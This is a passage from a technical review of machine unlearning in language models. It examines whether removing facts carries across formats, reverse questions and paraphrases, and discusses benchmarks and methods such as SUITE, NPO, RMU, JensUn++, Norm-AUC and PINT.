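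Because random answers may give the model no rule to generalize, Zhang and colleagues also trained on consistently wrong answers, which do follow a rule. Largely the same tasks resisted unlearning. The amount of data mattered more than they suggest, at least for some tasks. With 100 examples instead of 1,000, accuracy on BoolQ stayed at 77 percent.

The training also impaired tasks it was not meant to remove. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions well but did badly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The amount of forgetting depended more on which task was tested than on which task the training targeted. Many tasks suffered more from training on random answers to a different task than from training on random answers to the same task. A later theoretical analysis, *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), helps explain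 why such training is imprecise. Random labels push a model toward giving every answer the same score, not toward the behavior of a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. Adding training on retained examples can restore the right answers to those examples without restoring them for similar questions.

The tasks most relevant to symmetry are those where accuracy fell but stayed above its level before any fine-tuning. Training on right answers had improved the model on new examples, and training on random answers to the same questions only partly undid the improvement. Both phases used the same format and wording, so neither can explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues did not simply reverse the learning steps, so this doesn't contradict the symmetry of small updates, but it does show that a forget set as broad as the training set isn't always enough with this method. The skill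 itself also seemed to survive, since simple probes of the model's activations could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, even in tasks where the model had started answering at random.

### Do the gaps match those in learning?

In both learning and unlearning, training in one format often has a weaker effect in others, and the effect on multiple-choice questions can be larger or smaller than the effect on free answers.

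But the best-known format gap in learning does not clearly appear in ORT's unlearning results. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite biographies but answer hardly any questions about them. If unlearning had the same gap, gradient ascent on running text should have lowered performance on fill-in-the-blank prompts and had little effect on questions. On Llama 3, it lowered fill-in-the-blank performance by 49 percent and question answering by 42 percent, and the effect on questions was more selective. Llama 3 had presumably linked these facts to King's name long before, and changing that link would affect both formats. ROCR's results suggest the same.

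The multiple-choice gap is harder to interpret. Before unlearning, Llama 3 gave the right answer an average probability of between 42 and 77 percent in each of the four formats. It could already recall the facts in all of them, whereas the biography models never learned to get from a name to an answer. Nobody knows in which formats Llama 3 learned during pretraining that King was born in 1947. Its training data may have included quizzes with lettered options, in which case the surviving multiple-choice answers could come from a separately learned route that the forget set missed. Or the model may never have seen such a quiz, and works out the letter from a fact that gradient ascent only made harder to state. Both explanations predict the result in the table, but only the first would mean that unlearning in one format fails to reach another for the same reason learning does.

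Facts about famous people may also be unusually hard to unlearn. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) found that facts which occur more often in pretraining are harder to remove, and RWKU chose its people by Wikipedia page views. In models that also process images, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that knowledge added by fine-tuning collapses much faster under unlearning than knowledge from pretraining. A format gap measured on Stephen King therefore isn't directly comparable to one measured on an invented person. To test whether unlearning fails to reach the same formats that learning failed to reach, experimenters have to choose the formats in which the model first learns the fact.

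## Does removing "A is B" also remove "B is A"?

The answer to "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" is 73. The reverse question is "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?", and its answer is "Challenger". A forget set containing only questions like the first trains a model not to say 73, but "Challenger" is never the answer to any of them.

In the single-token model of the reversal curse, "A is B" and "B is A" depend on different weights, so a forget set containing only "A is B" would leave "B is A" untouched.

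Something similar happens in model editing, which replaces one fact with another. An edit can change the forward association and leave the reverse one unchanged, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) introduced BAKE, a benchmark for this problem.

### Direct and reverse questions about the Challenger

Peleg and colleagues tested both directions in unlearning with their dataset SUITE, which covers the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each of 25 facts per topic, it has a direct question like the one about seconds, a reverse question like the one about the shuttle, and an indirect question that doesn't name the topic. Each question comes in 15 variants, ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. A fact counts as known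 if the model reveals it in response to even one variant, so the scores are higher than the share of questions the model answers.

For comparison, Peleg and colleagues built a training set called LKF*, modeled on an older benchmark of lesser-known historical facts. It contains the same direct questions about the Challenger but no reverse ones. They used each set separately to unlearn the topic in a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights, then tested the results with SUITE.

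Three of the methods are new to this report. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem. JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea", and JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, trains it to refuse in a full sentence. In the table, "direct" and "reverse" are the shares of facts the model still knows, and "retained" is the share of correct answers to questions it should still answer.

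| Method | LKF*: direct | LKF*: reverse | LKF*: retained | SUITE: direct | SUITE: reverse | SUITE: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 100% | 51.1% | 92% | 100% | 51.1% |
| NPO | 16% | 92% | 40.8% | 8% | 0% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 39.5% | 12% | 24% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 46.9% | 8% | 96% | 49.8% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 8% | 23.8% | 4% | 0% | 45.2% |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 45.7% | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
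| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 47.1% | 0% | 0% | 50.5% |

After training on direct questions alone, the NPO and PDU models could still recall 23 of the 25 facts when asked in reverse. After training on SUITE, which includes reverse questions, the NPO model could recall none and the PDU model six. This suggests that some methods need a forget set that covers both directions. But three others removed most reverse recall without any reverse questions, and RMU removed little of it even with them.

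### Did the reverse questions make the difference?

The two training sets train the model almost equally on direct questions. LKF* has 16 versions of each direct question, and the SUITE forget set for this topic has 15 examples of each. The SUITE set also has three examples of each reverse question, so only one in six of its examples is reversed.

The retain data differ much more. LKF* protects 125 facts about other events, such as the Columbia disaster and Chernobyl. SUITE adds other facts about the Challenger shuttle, more distant topics, general knowledge, questions with the same form as the forget questions, and questions that use the word "Challenger" in another sense.

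The training settings also differ. For example, GradDiff's learning rate was ten times higher on LKF* than on SUITE. PDU allows a fairer comparison because the search for good settings included a SUITE run with the same learning rate and loss weights as the LKF* run. That SUITE run left 8 percent of facts known in reverse, compared with 92 percent on LKF*, and it preserved more retained knowledge (43.5 percent against 39.5). With NPO, the two runs in the table damaged retained knowledge by similar amounts, but their reverse scores were 92 and 0 percent. So for these two methods, neither stronger training nor general damage explains the drop.

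The retain data may still have contributed. SUITE pairs each forget question with a retain question in the same format. When Peleg and colleagues trained without this pairing, the share of facts that the model could still recall in reverse after PDU rose from 24 to 60 percent. They also tried leaving out several kinds of retain questions, but they didn't try leaving out the reverse forget questions, which would have been the most direct test.

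With 25 facts, each one accounts for 4 percentage points. The drop from 92 percent to zero is far too large to be due to chance on a few questions, but GradDiff, JensUn and JensUn++ differ on LKF* by only one or two facts.

### Twenty-five questions with one answer

A more serious problem is that a model can answer the reverse question about the Challenger without knowing the number. Only two space shuttles were lost, and the other, Columbia, broke apart on its return to Earth, so "Challenger" is the obvious answer whether the question mentions 73 seconds or 40. The reverse questions on a topic also share nearly the same answer, so a single surviving link from "shuttle disaster" to "Challenger" could make nearly all 25 facts count as known.

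The scores before unlearning support this suspicion. Across the four topics, Llama recalled 71 percent of the facts when asked directly and 91 percent when asked in reverse, so it could recall at least 20 of the 100 facts only in reverse. The gap was larger for a Ministral model (54 and 85 percent) and similar for a Qwen model (58 and 82 percent).

The 92 percent therefore shows that the NPO model could still name the Challenger from a description, not that it remembered 23 separate details. Peleg and colleagues required each description to fit only one topic, but such a description can still make the topic easy to guess. A useful control would be to change the detail and ask which shuttle broke apart 40 seconds after liftoff. If the model named the Challenger just as often, the original question would not test whether it knows the correct time.

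How much a reverse answer reveals also depends on the fact to be removed. Someone who asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds already knows the number, so the answer doesn't reveal it. But if the fact is a private person's illness, answering a question that describes the case and asks for the patient's name may do more harm than answering one that names the patient and asks about the illness.

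### Why some methods reach the reverse direction

RMU apparently trained the model to react to one capitalized word, so its failure on reverse questions has little to do with direction. After applying RMU to LKF*, Peleg and colleagues asked the model ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", such as which American company makes the muscle car of that name. It produced gibberish every time. When they wrote "challenger" with a small c, it gave readable answers and correctly named Dodge. Reverse questions don't contain the capitalized word because it is the answer they ask for.

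Indirect questions also omit the name, and they too recovered facts after unlearning. Direct questions recovered 4 percent of the facts from the RMU model, while direct and indirect questions together recovered 80 percent. It is less clear why RMU still failed after training on SUITE, whose reverse questions also lack the name. Raising the learning rate tenfold still left 76 percent of the facts recoverable through reverse questions, while retained knowledge fell to 18.8 percent.

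Including indirect questions raised the scores for NPO and PDU only from 16 to 28 percent and from 12 to 24 percent, respectively. After RMU, the same indirect questions recovered at least 19 of the 25 facts, so their difficulty alone doesn't explain the small increases. NPO and PDU had therefore made the details hard to retrieve even when the question didn't name the shuttle, but had left the name itself easy to retrieve.

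These two methods also damaged other knowledge about the shuttle. Accuracy on questions about the Challenger's earlier history fell from 44 percent before unlearning to 16 percent with NPO and 12 percent with PDU. The NPO model dated the shuttle's first flight to 1981 instead of 1983. The models lost facts they should have kept when "Challenger" was in the question, but still had the link that unlearning was meant to remove when "Challenger" was the answer. Separate storage for the two directions would produce this pattern, although the easy reverse questions probably exaggerate it.

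GradDiff removed facts in the reverse direction on LKF* largely by damaging the model. The model lost more than half of the knowledge it was meant to keep, and its general knowledge score fell from 86 to 64 percent.

JensUn and JensUn++ did not cause this general damage, scoring 88 and 87 percent on general knowledge. Their advantage may come from training the model to give the same refusal to every forget question. Direct and reverse questions share phrases such as "broke apart" and "after liftoff". NPO trains the model not to answer "73 seconds" after these phrases, which makes little difference when the right answer is "Challenger". Refusal training teaches it to answer "No idea" after the same phrases, which makes every other answer less likely, including "Challenger".

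By the same reasoning, refusals should spread to related questions that the model ought to answer, and they did. LKF* has no retain questions about the Challenger shuttle, and training on it with either refusal method cut correct answers about the shuttle's earlier history from 44 percent to zero. The model trained with JensUn++ refused even to say when the shuttle first flew.

### Three models and four topics

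If this explanation is right, refusal methods should do better on reverse questions elsewhere too. The table shows the results when Peleg and colleagues used SUITE to unlearn all four topics at once. In each cell, the left number is the share of facts still known on direct or indirect questions, and the right is the share still known on reverse questions.

| Method | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Ministral 3, 3 billion | Qwen 3.5, 9 billion |
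|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 74% / 91% | 60% / 85% | 67% / 82% |
| GradDiff | 17% / 23% | 9% / 29% | 24% / 47% |
| NPO | 14% / 26% | 30% / 45% | 12% / 37% |
| PDU | 31% / 46% | 15% / 59% | 10% / 33% |
| JensUn | 8% / 0% | 11% / 10% | 4% / 0% |
| JensUn++ | 5% / 3% | 0% / 0% | 9% / 1% |

GradDiff, NPO and PDU make the right answer less likely without teaching a refusal. In all nine cases, they left more facts known in reverse than forward, even though the forget set contained reverse questions. The two refusal methods never did this. Reverse questions were easier to begin with and made up a small part of the forget set, but both were equally true for the refusal methods.

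The pattern was less regular when they unlearned the topics one after another. On Qwen, for instance, NPO left 5 percent of facts known on direct or indirect questions and none on reverse questions, but it also cut retained knowledge from 52 to 30 percent.

Results also varied by topic. In the Llama model that unlearned all topics at once, GradDiff, NPO and PDU each left 92 percent of the Salem facts known in reverse, so including reverse questions in the forget set did not guarantee removal in that direction. NPO left none of the facts about Steve Jobs or Britney Spears known in reverse. Peleg and colleagues had picked Salem as an isolated episode whose removal should have few side effects, and they had tuned the methods only on the Challenger topic. The answer to a question about accusations of witchcraft in 1692 may be even easier to guess than the answer to one about a shuttle disaster.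 The retain set also includes questions about other places called Salem, which may have helped the model retain the name.

Reverse questions did not always reveal more facts than other rewordings, but they did for the three methods without refusals. Peleg and colleagues also disguised the direct questions in ten ways, for example by translating them into French or Spanish, scrambling the words or assigning the model a role. In the same Llama model, these disguised questions together revealed 4 percent of the facts after GradDiff, 8 percent after NPO and 16 percent after PDU, compared with 23, 26 and 46 percent for reverse questions.

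Further training on the retain questions alone brought back some of the removed facts. With JensUn++ on Ministral, the share of facts known on direct or indirect questions rose from 0 to 21 percent, but the share known on reverse questions rose only to 2 percent. With GradDiff on Llama, the share known on reverse questions doubled from 23 to 46 percent, while the share known on direct or indirect questions rose from 17 to 28 percent. Facts can thus become accessible again much more in one direction than in the other.

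### What the broader forget set costs

Covering both directions did not generally make models lose more of the knowledge they were meant to keep, because SUITE also broadens the retain set. Of the six methods in the Challenger experiment, only NPO retained less after SUITE than after LKF*, by one percentage point. GradDiff retained almost twice as much after SUITE as after LKF*.

The remaining losses are mostly in facts close to the topic. After Llama had unlearned all four topics in turn, its accuracy on other facts about the shuttle, Jobs and Spears had fallen from 44 percent to between 17 and 31 percent with most methods, and to 39 percent with JensUn++. Even with JensUn++, the model refused to name the friend who went to India with Steve Jobs in 1974, although it had answered correctly before and the trip has nothing to do with his illness. On the most distant topics, accuracy with JensUn++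 fell only from 57 to 55 percent.

JensUn++ also depends on how it teaches the refusal. The refusal follows the question immediately in half of the training examples and comes after one or more tokens of the true answer in the rest, so the model learns to stop even after it has started to reveal the fact. Without these interrupted answers, the share of Challenger facts known on any type of question rose from 0 to 48 percent, and the share known on reverse questions rose to 16 percent. The training loss was still below one millionth, which shows that a model can fit its forget examples almost perfectly and still reveal the facts in other wordings.

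### Should the reverse question be part of the request?

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Erasing Without Remembering* that removing "A is B" should also remove "B is A". If a model unlearns that Prince Charles's son is Prince William, they want it to stop naming Charles as William's father too. Their "unlearning scope" also includes rewordings, other names for the same person, and questions that need one more step of reasoning, such as when Charles's son was born.

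They tested 13 existing methods and their own, PERMU, on a Phi model with 1.3 billion weights that they had fine-tuned on questions from the ZsRE dataset. PERMU adds noise to the words that most influence the model's answer, usually the subject's name. It then trains the model toward its predictions with the noise minus a fraction of its normal predictions. The scores below measure how much of the right answer's wording appears in the response, so lower scores mean more forgetting. The reference is a model trained without the target facts.

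| Question | 13 existing methods | PERMU | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed relation | 82–97 | 74 | 50 |
| Another name for the subject | 65–97 | 87 | 50 |
| One more reasoning step | 82–99 | 86 | 49 |

Every method left the reversed answers far more available than they were in the reference model. PERMU came closest to the reference model. It preserved about as much other knowledge as DPO, which scored 83 on reversed relations.

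But Wang and colleagues don't report scores on the original questions beside these, so we can't tell from the table whether removal failed to carry over from one direction to the other or hardly worked at all. Weak unlearning is a real possibility, because none of the 13 methods got a Llama 2 model's score below 87 on questions about Harry Potter, even in the original wording. The paper also gives identical scores for reversed relations and renamed subjects, which are different sets of questions, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

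They did report scores for a larger model, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on both the original questions and questions needing another reasoning step. Scores ranged from 56 to 63 on the original questions and from 72 to 76 on those with the extra step. That is better evidence of a gap, but only for indirect questions, not reversed ones.

Whether unlearning should also remove the reverse answer depends on what someone wants removed. Suppose one document says that Charles's son is William and another says that William's father is Charles. If a publisher wants only the first document's influence removed, the reference model, retrained without that document, will still have been trained on the second and should still be able to name William's father. If the request is to remove the family relationship, unlearning must remove both directions.

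Leaving one direction in place can also undo the removal of the other. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls removal superficial if the remaining facts still imply the target. Its example target is the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model can still name Wyatt's parent, anyone with a list of possible children can find Camila's child by asking who each one's parent is.

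### How to test direction properly

Experimenters could separate the effect of direction from the effects of guessing and the mix of retain data by teaching a model invented facts and controlling both directions from the start. Each fact might pair a name with a description that fits nobody else. BAKE similarly tests for an answer in reverse only where the relation has a single right one, and otherwise uses a yes-or-no judgment. Every fact also needs its own answer, so that one surviving link cannot reveal 25 facts.

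One group of facts would appear in training only with the name first, and another in both orders, each in many wordings. The experimenters would then unlearn one direction or both with the same number of examples. The two views of storage predict different results:

| Directions taught | Direction unlearned | If each direction has its own store | If both share a store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name to description | Name to description | No reverse answers before or after | No reverse answers before or after |
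| Both | Name to description | Description still leads to name | Both directions close |
| Both | Description to name | Name still leads to description | Both directions close |
| Both | Both | Both directions close | Both directions close |

The facts taught in one direction would serve as a control, and unlearning both directions would confirm that the method is strong enough to block both. The experiment should include a refusal method as well as NPO, since refusals can spread to the reverse question even if the model retains the reverse link. *GONE* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, turns facts into reversed fill-in-the-blank statements, which would add a second format. With 400 facts per group, the standard error of a score near 50 percent would be 2.5 points, compared with 10 points for 25 facts.

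*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) already has part of this design, but it tests editing rather than unlearning. It compares small models that suffer from the reversal curse with models that don't. In the models without the curse, a probe could represent each family relation as a matrix linking two people's activations, which can be read in either direction. In the others, the same kind of probe almost always failed. The experimenters then changed 50 marriages, one at a time, by training a single layer on one forward statement. They concluded that the two-way structure makes such edits consistent. If unlearning works the same way, one forward forget set could remove both directions of a fact in one model and only one direction in another, even if both models had answered every question correctly beforehand.

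## Does the way a fact was learned change how well it can be removed?

Models that can answer the same questions about a person may have learned the answers from very different texts. One may have seen each fact in a single sentence, another in several wordings, and a third only inside a paragraph about the person's whole life. If the training text affects how a model stores a fact, unlearning with the same forget set may work well on one of these models and badly on another.

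Wu and colleagues tested this in June 2025 with their invented people, such as Reid Perry, and with TOFU's invented authors.

### One wording or three

They fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion weights), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) on the facts about people. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on the facts about the authors. One copy of each model learned every fact from a single text, and another learned each fact from three wordings written by GPT-4o. They then used either gradient ascent or task-vector subtraction to try to remove 100 of the 862 facts about people, or the 40 facts about two of the authors. The forget set contained either the exact training texts, one new wording per fact or three new wordings per fact.

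They measured what a model knew by the average probability it gave the right completion on wordings that appeared in neither training nor unlearning. Before unlearning, Llama 2 scored 0.47 on the people if it had learned each fact from one wording and 0.68 if it had learned from three. On the training sentences, it scored above 0.9 either way. Extra wordings therefore helped extraction, as they did in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, although these pretrained models could already extract a good deal after learning from one sentence. On the authors, where the score covers a whole written answer, it rose only from 0.12 with one wording to 0.16 with three.

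### A score for selective removal

Both methods have a strength setting, which is the number of steps for gradient ascent and the multiple α for task vectors. As the strength increases, the model loses other facts along with the target facts. Wu and colleagues summarize this trade-off in a score called Norm-AUC, for "normalized area under the curve". An invented example with three strengths shows how the score works.

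| Strength | Target facts | Other facts | Target facts, share of start | Other facts, share of start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| High | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.4 |

The last two columns give three points on a graph, with the target facts on the horizontal axis and the other facts on the vertical axis. The area under the line through these points is

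0.5 × (0.4 + 0.8)/2 + 0.5 × (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75

If both kinds of fact disappeared at the same rate, the line would be the diagonal and the area would be 0.5. If the targets disappeared without any other loss, the area would be 1.

Norm-AUC therefore measures how selective removal is, not how many ways of eliciting a fact it blocks. A target fact with a probability of 0.2 on each of three test sentences counts the same as one with 0, 0 and 0.6, although the second is still easy to elicit with one of the sentences. The score also doesn't compare the model with a retrained reference.

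After unlearning with task vectors and the exact training texts, Llama 2 scored 0.57 on facts about people if it had learned each fact from one wording and 0.65 if it had learned each from three. Wu and colleagues report that three wordings did at least as well as one in 44 of 48 such comparisons. Their table shows 43, and the five exceptions are all in Norm-AUC.

Half of the 48 comparisons use a second score, AUC, which adds little evidence. It keeps the original probabilities and joins each curve to the point (1, 1) by a straight line. If the target facts and the other facts both start at probability s, then

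AUC = 0.5 + s² × (Norm-AUC − 0.5)

A model that starts with a higher s gets a higher AUC even if its unlearning is no more selective. For example, when the experimenters used task vectors and one new wording, Llama 2 had a Norm-AUC of 0.62 in both conditions. The formula predicts AUCs of about 0.53 and 0.56, close to the reported 0.53 and 0.57. Three wordings gave a higher AUC in all 24 comparisons, but a higher Norm-AUC in only 18, with one tie and five lower scores. The 24 comparisons come from only four pairs of fine-tuned models, so they are far from independent.

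### Well-taught facts are harder to dislodge

Extra wordings could make unlearning more selective by making the target facts easier to remove or the other facts harder to damage. To separate these possibilities, Wu and colleagues added models that learned three wordings of only the target facts or only the other facts in the version of the study published at the ICLR conference in 2026. The table gives the Norm-AUC averaged over both unlearning methods and over forget sets with one and three new wordings.

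| Model and facts | All facts in one wording | Only target facts in three | Only other facts in three | All facts in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, people | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2, people | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3, people | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2, authors | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3, authors | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Teaching only the target facts in three wordings made removal less selective in 19 of the 20 comparisons behind these averages. Teaching only the other facts that way made removal more selective in 19 comparisons and no different in one. The simplest explanation is that a well-taught fact is harder to remove, whether or not it is the target. When all facts had three wordings, the two effects partly cancelled out, and most of the remaining gain in selectivity probably came from better protection of the other facts.

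The 2025 and 2026 versions both recommend paraphrasing the training data to make later unlearning more effective. But a developer who paraphrases only the facts that people are likely to want removed would make the problem worse.

The gain from paraphrasing everything is also small by other measures. Wu and colleagues report the probability of correct completions for the facts a model should keep, after unlearning had lowered the probability for the target facts to 0.10. For Llama 2 and the invented people, it was between 0.14 and 0.22 when every fact was taught in one wording, and between 0.15 and 0.25 when every fact was taught in three. These probabilities had started at 0.47 and 0.68 respectively, so both fell by more than half. With GradDiff, which also trains on the retained facts, teaching everything in three wordings raised Norm-AUC by at most 0.003 on people and by about 0.05 on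 authors.

All five exceptions from 2025 involved either Llama 3 or forget sets made of exact training texts. The 2026 version leaves out both, so its results look more uniform than those of the full set of experiments.

### More wordings or more repetition?

Wu and colleagues trained for the same number of passes in each condition, so a fact with three wordings got three times as much training as a fact with one. Without a model that sees the same sentence three times as often, we can't tell whether variety or repetition made the facts harder to remove. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by showing each version of a biography less often.

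*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* gives the amount of training a larger role. The study trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 biographies modeled on Allen-Zhu and Li's, mixed with questions about half of the people. A sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the rest. By the end of training, the models scored around 80 percent on questions about the people they had seen only in biographies.

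The experimenters then removed one attribute at a time, using only questions and answers. When they removed employers from the smallest model with gradient ascent, its score on questions about the target people fell below 20 percent, whether those people had appeared often or rarely. But it could still complete many of their biographies with the right employer, and on this test, unlike on the questions, it scored about 20 points higher for the people it had seen more often.

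Refusal training hid the facts even more superficially. The models learned to answer "I don't know", but they still scored at least 98 percent on completing the biographies. With gradient ascent, larger models kept more of the biography text than smaller ones while losing the answers to questions. The largest had only 210 million weights, so this is weak evidence of how the trend continues in larger models.

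These experiments don't separate repetition from variety either, because the extra biographies used newly drawn sentence templates. The paper's test on OLMo compared common and rare real-world facts, such as the capitals of countries. At the same level of damage to other abilities, common facts were harder to remove. Even when the model stopped giving the answers, its performance on true-or-false questions about them stayed at 99 percent or more of its original level. This test has the same limitation, because a capital that the web mentions a hundred times as often as another probably also appears in many more wordings.

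### One forget wording or three

If a model stored a fact separately for each wording, training it to forget the fact in a new wording would be nearly useless. If it instead stored the fact with the person's name, one new wording would work nearly as well as several.

The next table tests this by averaging the 2025 Norm-AUC results over the four combinations of model and dataset.

| Forget set | Gradient ascent, taught in one wording | Gradient ascent, taught in three | Task vector, taught in one wording | Task vector, taught in three |
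|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact training texts | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| One new wording | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Three new wordings | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

With gradient ascent, the wording of the text used for forgetting hardly mattered. A new wording worked slightly better than the training text, and three new wordings worked hardly better than one. This supports the view that different wordings of a fact share storage, at least when they all ask for the fact in much the same format.

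Task vectors gained about 0.05 from using three new wordings instead of one. The variety could explain this, but so could the extra training. The method trains its overfitted copy for 20 passes over the forget set, so tripling the number of texts triples the training. Gradient ascent takes the same number of steps whatever the size of the forget set.

The number of forget texts also complicates the comparison between 0.57 and 0.65 for Llama 2, because facts taught in three wordings have three exact training texts each instead of one. When both forget sets had one new wording per fact, both scores were 0.62, and with three new wordings per fact, they were 0.69 and 0.72. Much of the apparent advantage of learning from three wordings may therefore come from unlearning with three texts per fact.

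The tests so far used new sentences, but Wu and colleagues also measured how selectively unlearning removed facts when the forget set reused the training sentences. With gradient ascent, facts taught in one wording had an average Norm-AUC of 0.70 when the forget set repeated that wording and 0.59 when it used a new one. For facts taught in three wordings, the scores were 0.66 with the three training wordings and 0.63 with three new ones.

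The toy model with shared and specific weights produces this pattern because training on more phrasings moves more of the knowledge into the shared weight. The evidence from real models is uneven. The pattern appears in Llama 2 on both datasets, most clearly on the author dataset, where the scores for facts taught in one wording were 0.90 and 0.63. In Llama 3, the exact texts had a similar advantage regardless of how the facts were taught, and in Gemma they had little or no advantage.

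These results best fit a mixture of shared and separate storage, with a large part shared across wordings and a smaller part specific to each sentence. Neither kind of storage alone fits all of them. If every wording had its own store, it would be hard to explain why unlearning works with new wordings. Facts taught in three wordings are harder to remove, which seems to favor separate stores, but they also received three times as much training, which would make a single shared store harder to erase too. The experiments don't show whether the shared part extends to other formats or to reverse questions.

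### Facts taught in the same paragraph

Real documents rarely state one fact at a time. In another set of experiments, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o combine all the facts about a person into one paragraph, and write three versions with the facts in different orders. One paragraph begins with Richard Perry's year and state of birth, then gives his job, his wife and his four children. The researchers trained the models on these paragraphs, then tried to remove the same 100 scattered facts as before.

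They also tried two changes that should make removal easier. In the first, the targets were all the facts about certain people, so no paragraph mixed facts to remove with facts to keep. In the second, the targets stayed scattered, but each fact in a paragraph had its own sentence. The table gives Norm-AUC averaged over both methods and both kinds of new forget wording. The Qwen3 figures come from the 2026 version.

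| Model | Separate texts | Paragraphs | Paragraphs, whole people removed | Paragraphs, one sentence per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

After learning from ordinary paragraphs, most models lost the target facts and the other facts at about the same rate, though Gemma lost the other facts slightly faster. Adding more wordings to the forget set didn't help gradient ascent. On Llama 2, for instance, it scored 0.50 with one new wording and 0.49 with three.

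Differences in how well the models knew the facts don't explain this failure. Llama 2 gave the right completion almost the same probability after learning from paragraphs (0.46) as after learning from one sentence per fact (0.47), but its Norm-AUC was about 0.1 lower after learning from paragraphs. Two models can therefore be equally good at extracting facts and still differ in how selectively those facts can be removed.

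One reason may be that training on varied biographies links a person's facts to their name, as Allen-Zhu and Li's probes found. If a model ties everything about Richard Perry to his name, weakening that link to remove one fact may weaken the others too. Varied training text, which makes a fact easier to retrieve with a question, would then also make it hard to remove without affecting other facts about the same person.

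But the name can't be the whole explanation, because giving each fact its own sentence helped even though the facts still appeared together. Wu and colleagues think the overlapping wording links the facts. Another possibility is that single-sentence training resembles the forget set and the test, which also use single sentences, so the unlearning update affects the target fact more directly. Training on separate sentences but unlearning and testing with prose would help distinguish these explanations.

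Removing all the facts about a person, rather than scattered facts, improved scores most when the method also trained on facts to keep. In the 2026 version, GradDiff scored about 0.47 when it removed scattered facts from a Llama 2 model that had learned one long answer about each author. When it removed all the facts about two authors, it scored 0.65 with one wording of each fact to forget and 0.73 with three. This is more encouraging for someone who wants to be removed from a model entirely than for someone who wants only a birth date or an illness removed.

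### Removing one fact and keeping another

A different unlearning method may be able to remove one fact about a person and keep the rest. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) tested this with 1,024 invented people whose names and attributes came from the lists used for Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. They taught a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model each person's occupation and university major, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 people but not their majors.

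Their method, PINT, tries to make the model's internal activations just before an answer uninformative about that answer. It does this by minimizing a measure of statistical dependence called HSIC:

HSIC = (1/m²) × Σᵥ ‖ Σ (φⱼ − μ) ‖²

Here m is the number of answers in a batch, φⱼ is the activation before answer j, and μ is the average of the φⱼ. The inner sum is over answers equal to v, such as "Manager". Suppose φ is a single number, and it is 1 for two managers and −1 for two doctors. The average is 0, so HSIC is (2² + (−2)²)/16, or 0.5. If φ is instead 1 for one manager and one doctor and −1 for the other two people, both inner sums are zero, and so is HSIC. The activations still vary between people but no longer indicate occupation.

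RMU and PINT both brought accuracy on occupations close to the 12.5 percent expected from guessing among eight options. But accuracy on majors, which had been 99 percent, fell to 19 percent with RMU and only to 97 percent with PINT. RMU pushes all forget-set activations toward the same vector. This also lowers HSIC, but it removes all the differences between people, which may be why RMU did so much more damage to accuracy on majors.

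The retain set covered the majors of only half of the target people. Even if PINT preserved all of those, it must have preserved about 94 percent of the rest to reach 97 percent overall, so it also protected facts it was not trained to keep.

Shkabrii and colleagues taught each attribute through four question wordings, used the same four to remove it, and tested the removal on two others. The removal carried over to the new wordings, but these were also questions. Because the researchers taught all the facts in the same way, the experiment can't show whether teaching them differently would have changed the result. They also never used biographies as training text. Each fact had its own questions, and occupation and major were statistically independent, so the setup was closer to Wu and colleagues' separate texts than to their paragraphs. The obvious next test is to teach the same two attributes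 in a shared paragraph and see whether PINT can still separate them.

### Facts from pretraining

Wu and colleagues taught all their facts by fine-tuning, shortly before removing them. *The Dual Nature of Unlearning* (2026) uses 28,600 facts from the database Wikidata to compare removing facts learned in fine-tuning with removing facts learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning a model on the forget data before unlearning made forgetting smoother and retention 10 to 50 percent higher.

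This seems to conflict with the finding that extra training makes a fact harder to remove. But the extra training here came last and used the data that unlearning would target, so it may have made the model rely more on a route to the fact that the forget set could block. If so, routes from pretraining could survive, and a test close to the forget set would overstate how completely the fact was removed. The order in which a model is trained on different wordings may therefore matter as much as their number, as it did in Yu and colleagues' experiment with unsafe requests.

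## Does removal follow the same routes as learning?

When a model learns a fact in one language, it usually becomes somewhat better at answering questions about it in others. If unlearning mirrored learning, removing the fact in that language would lower accuracy in each of the others by about as much as learning had raised it. Translation is a demanding test because it changes nearly every word of a question but keeps the fact.

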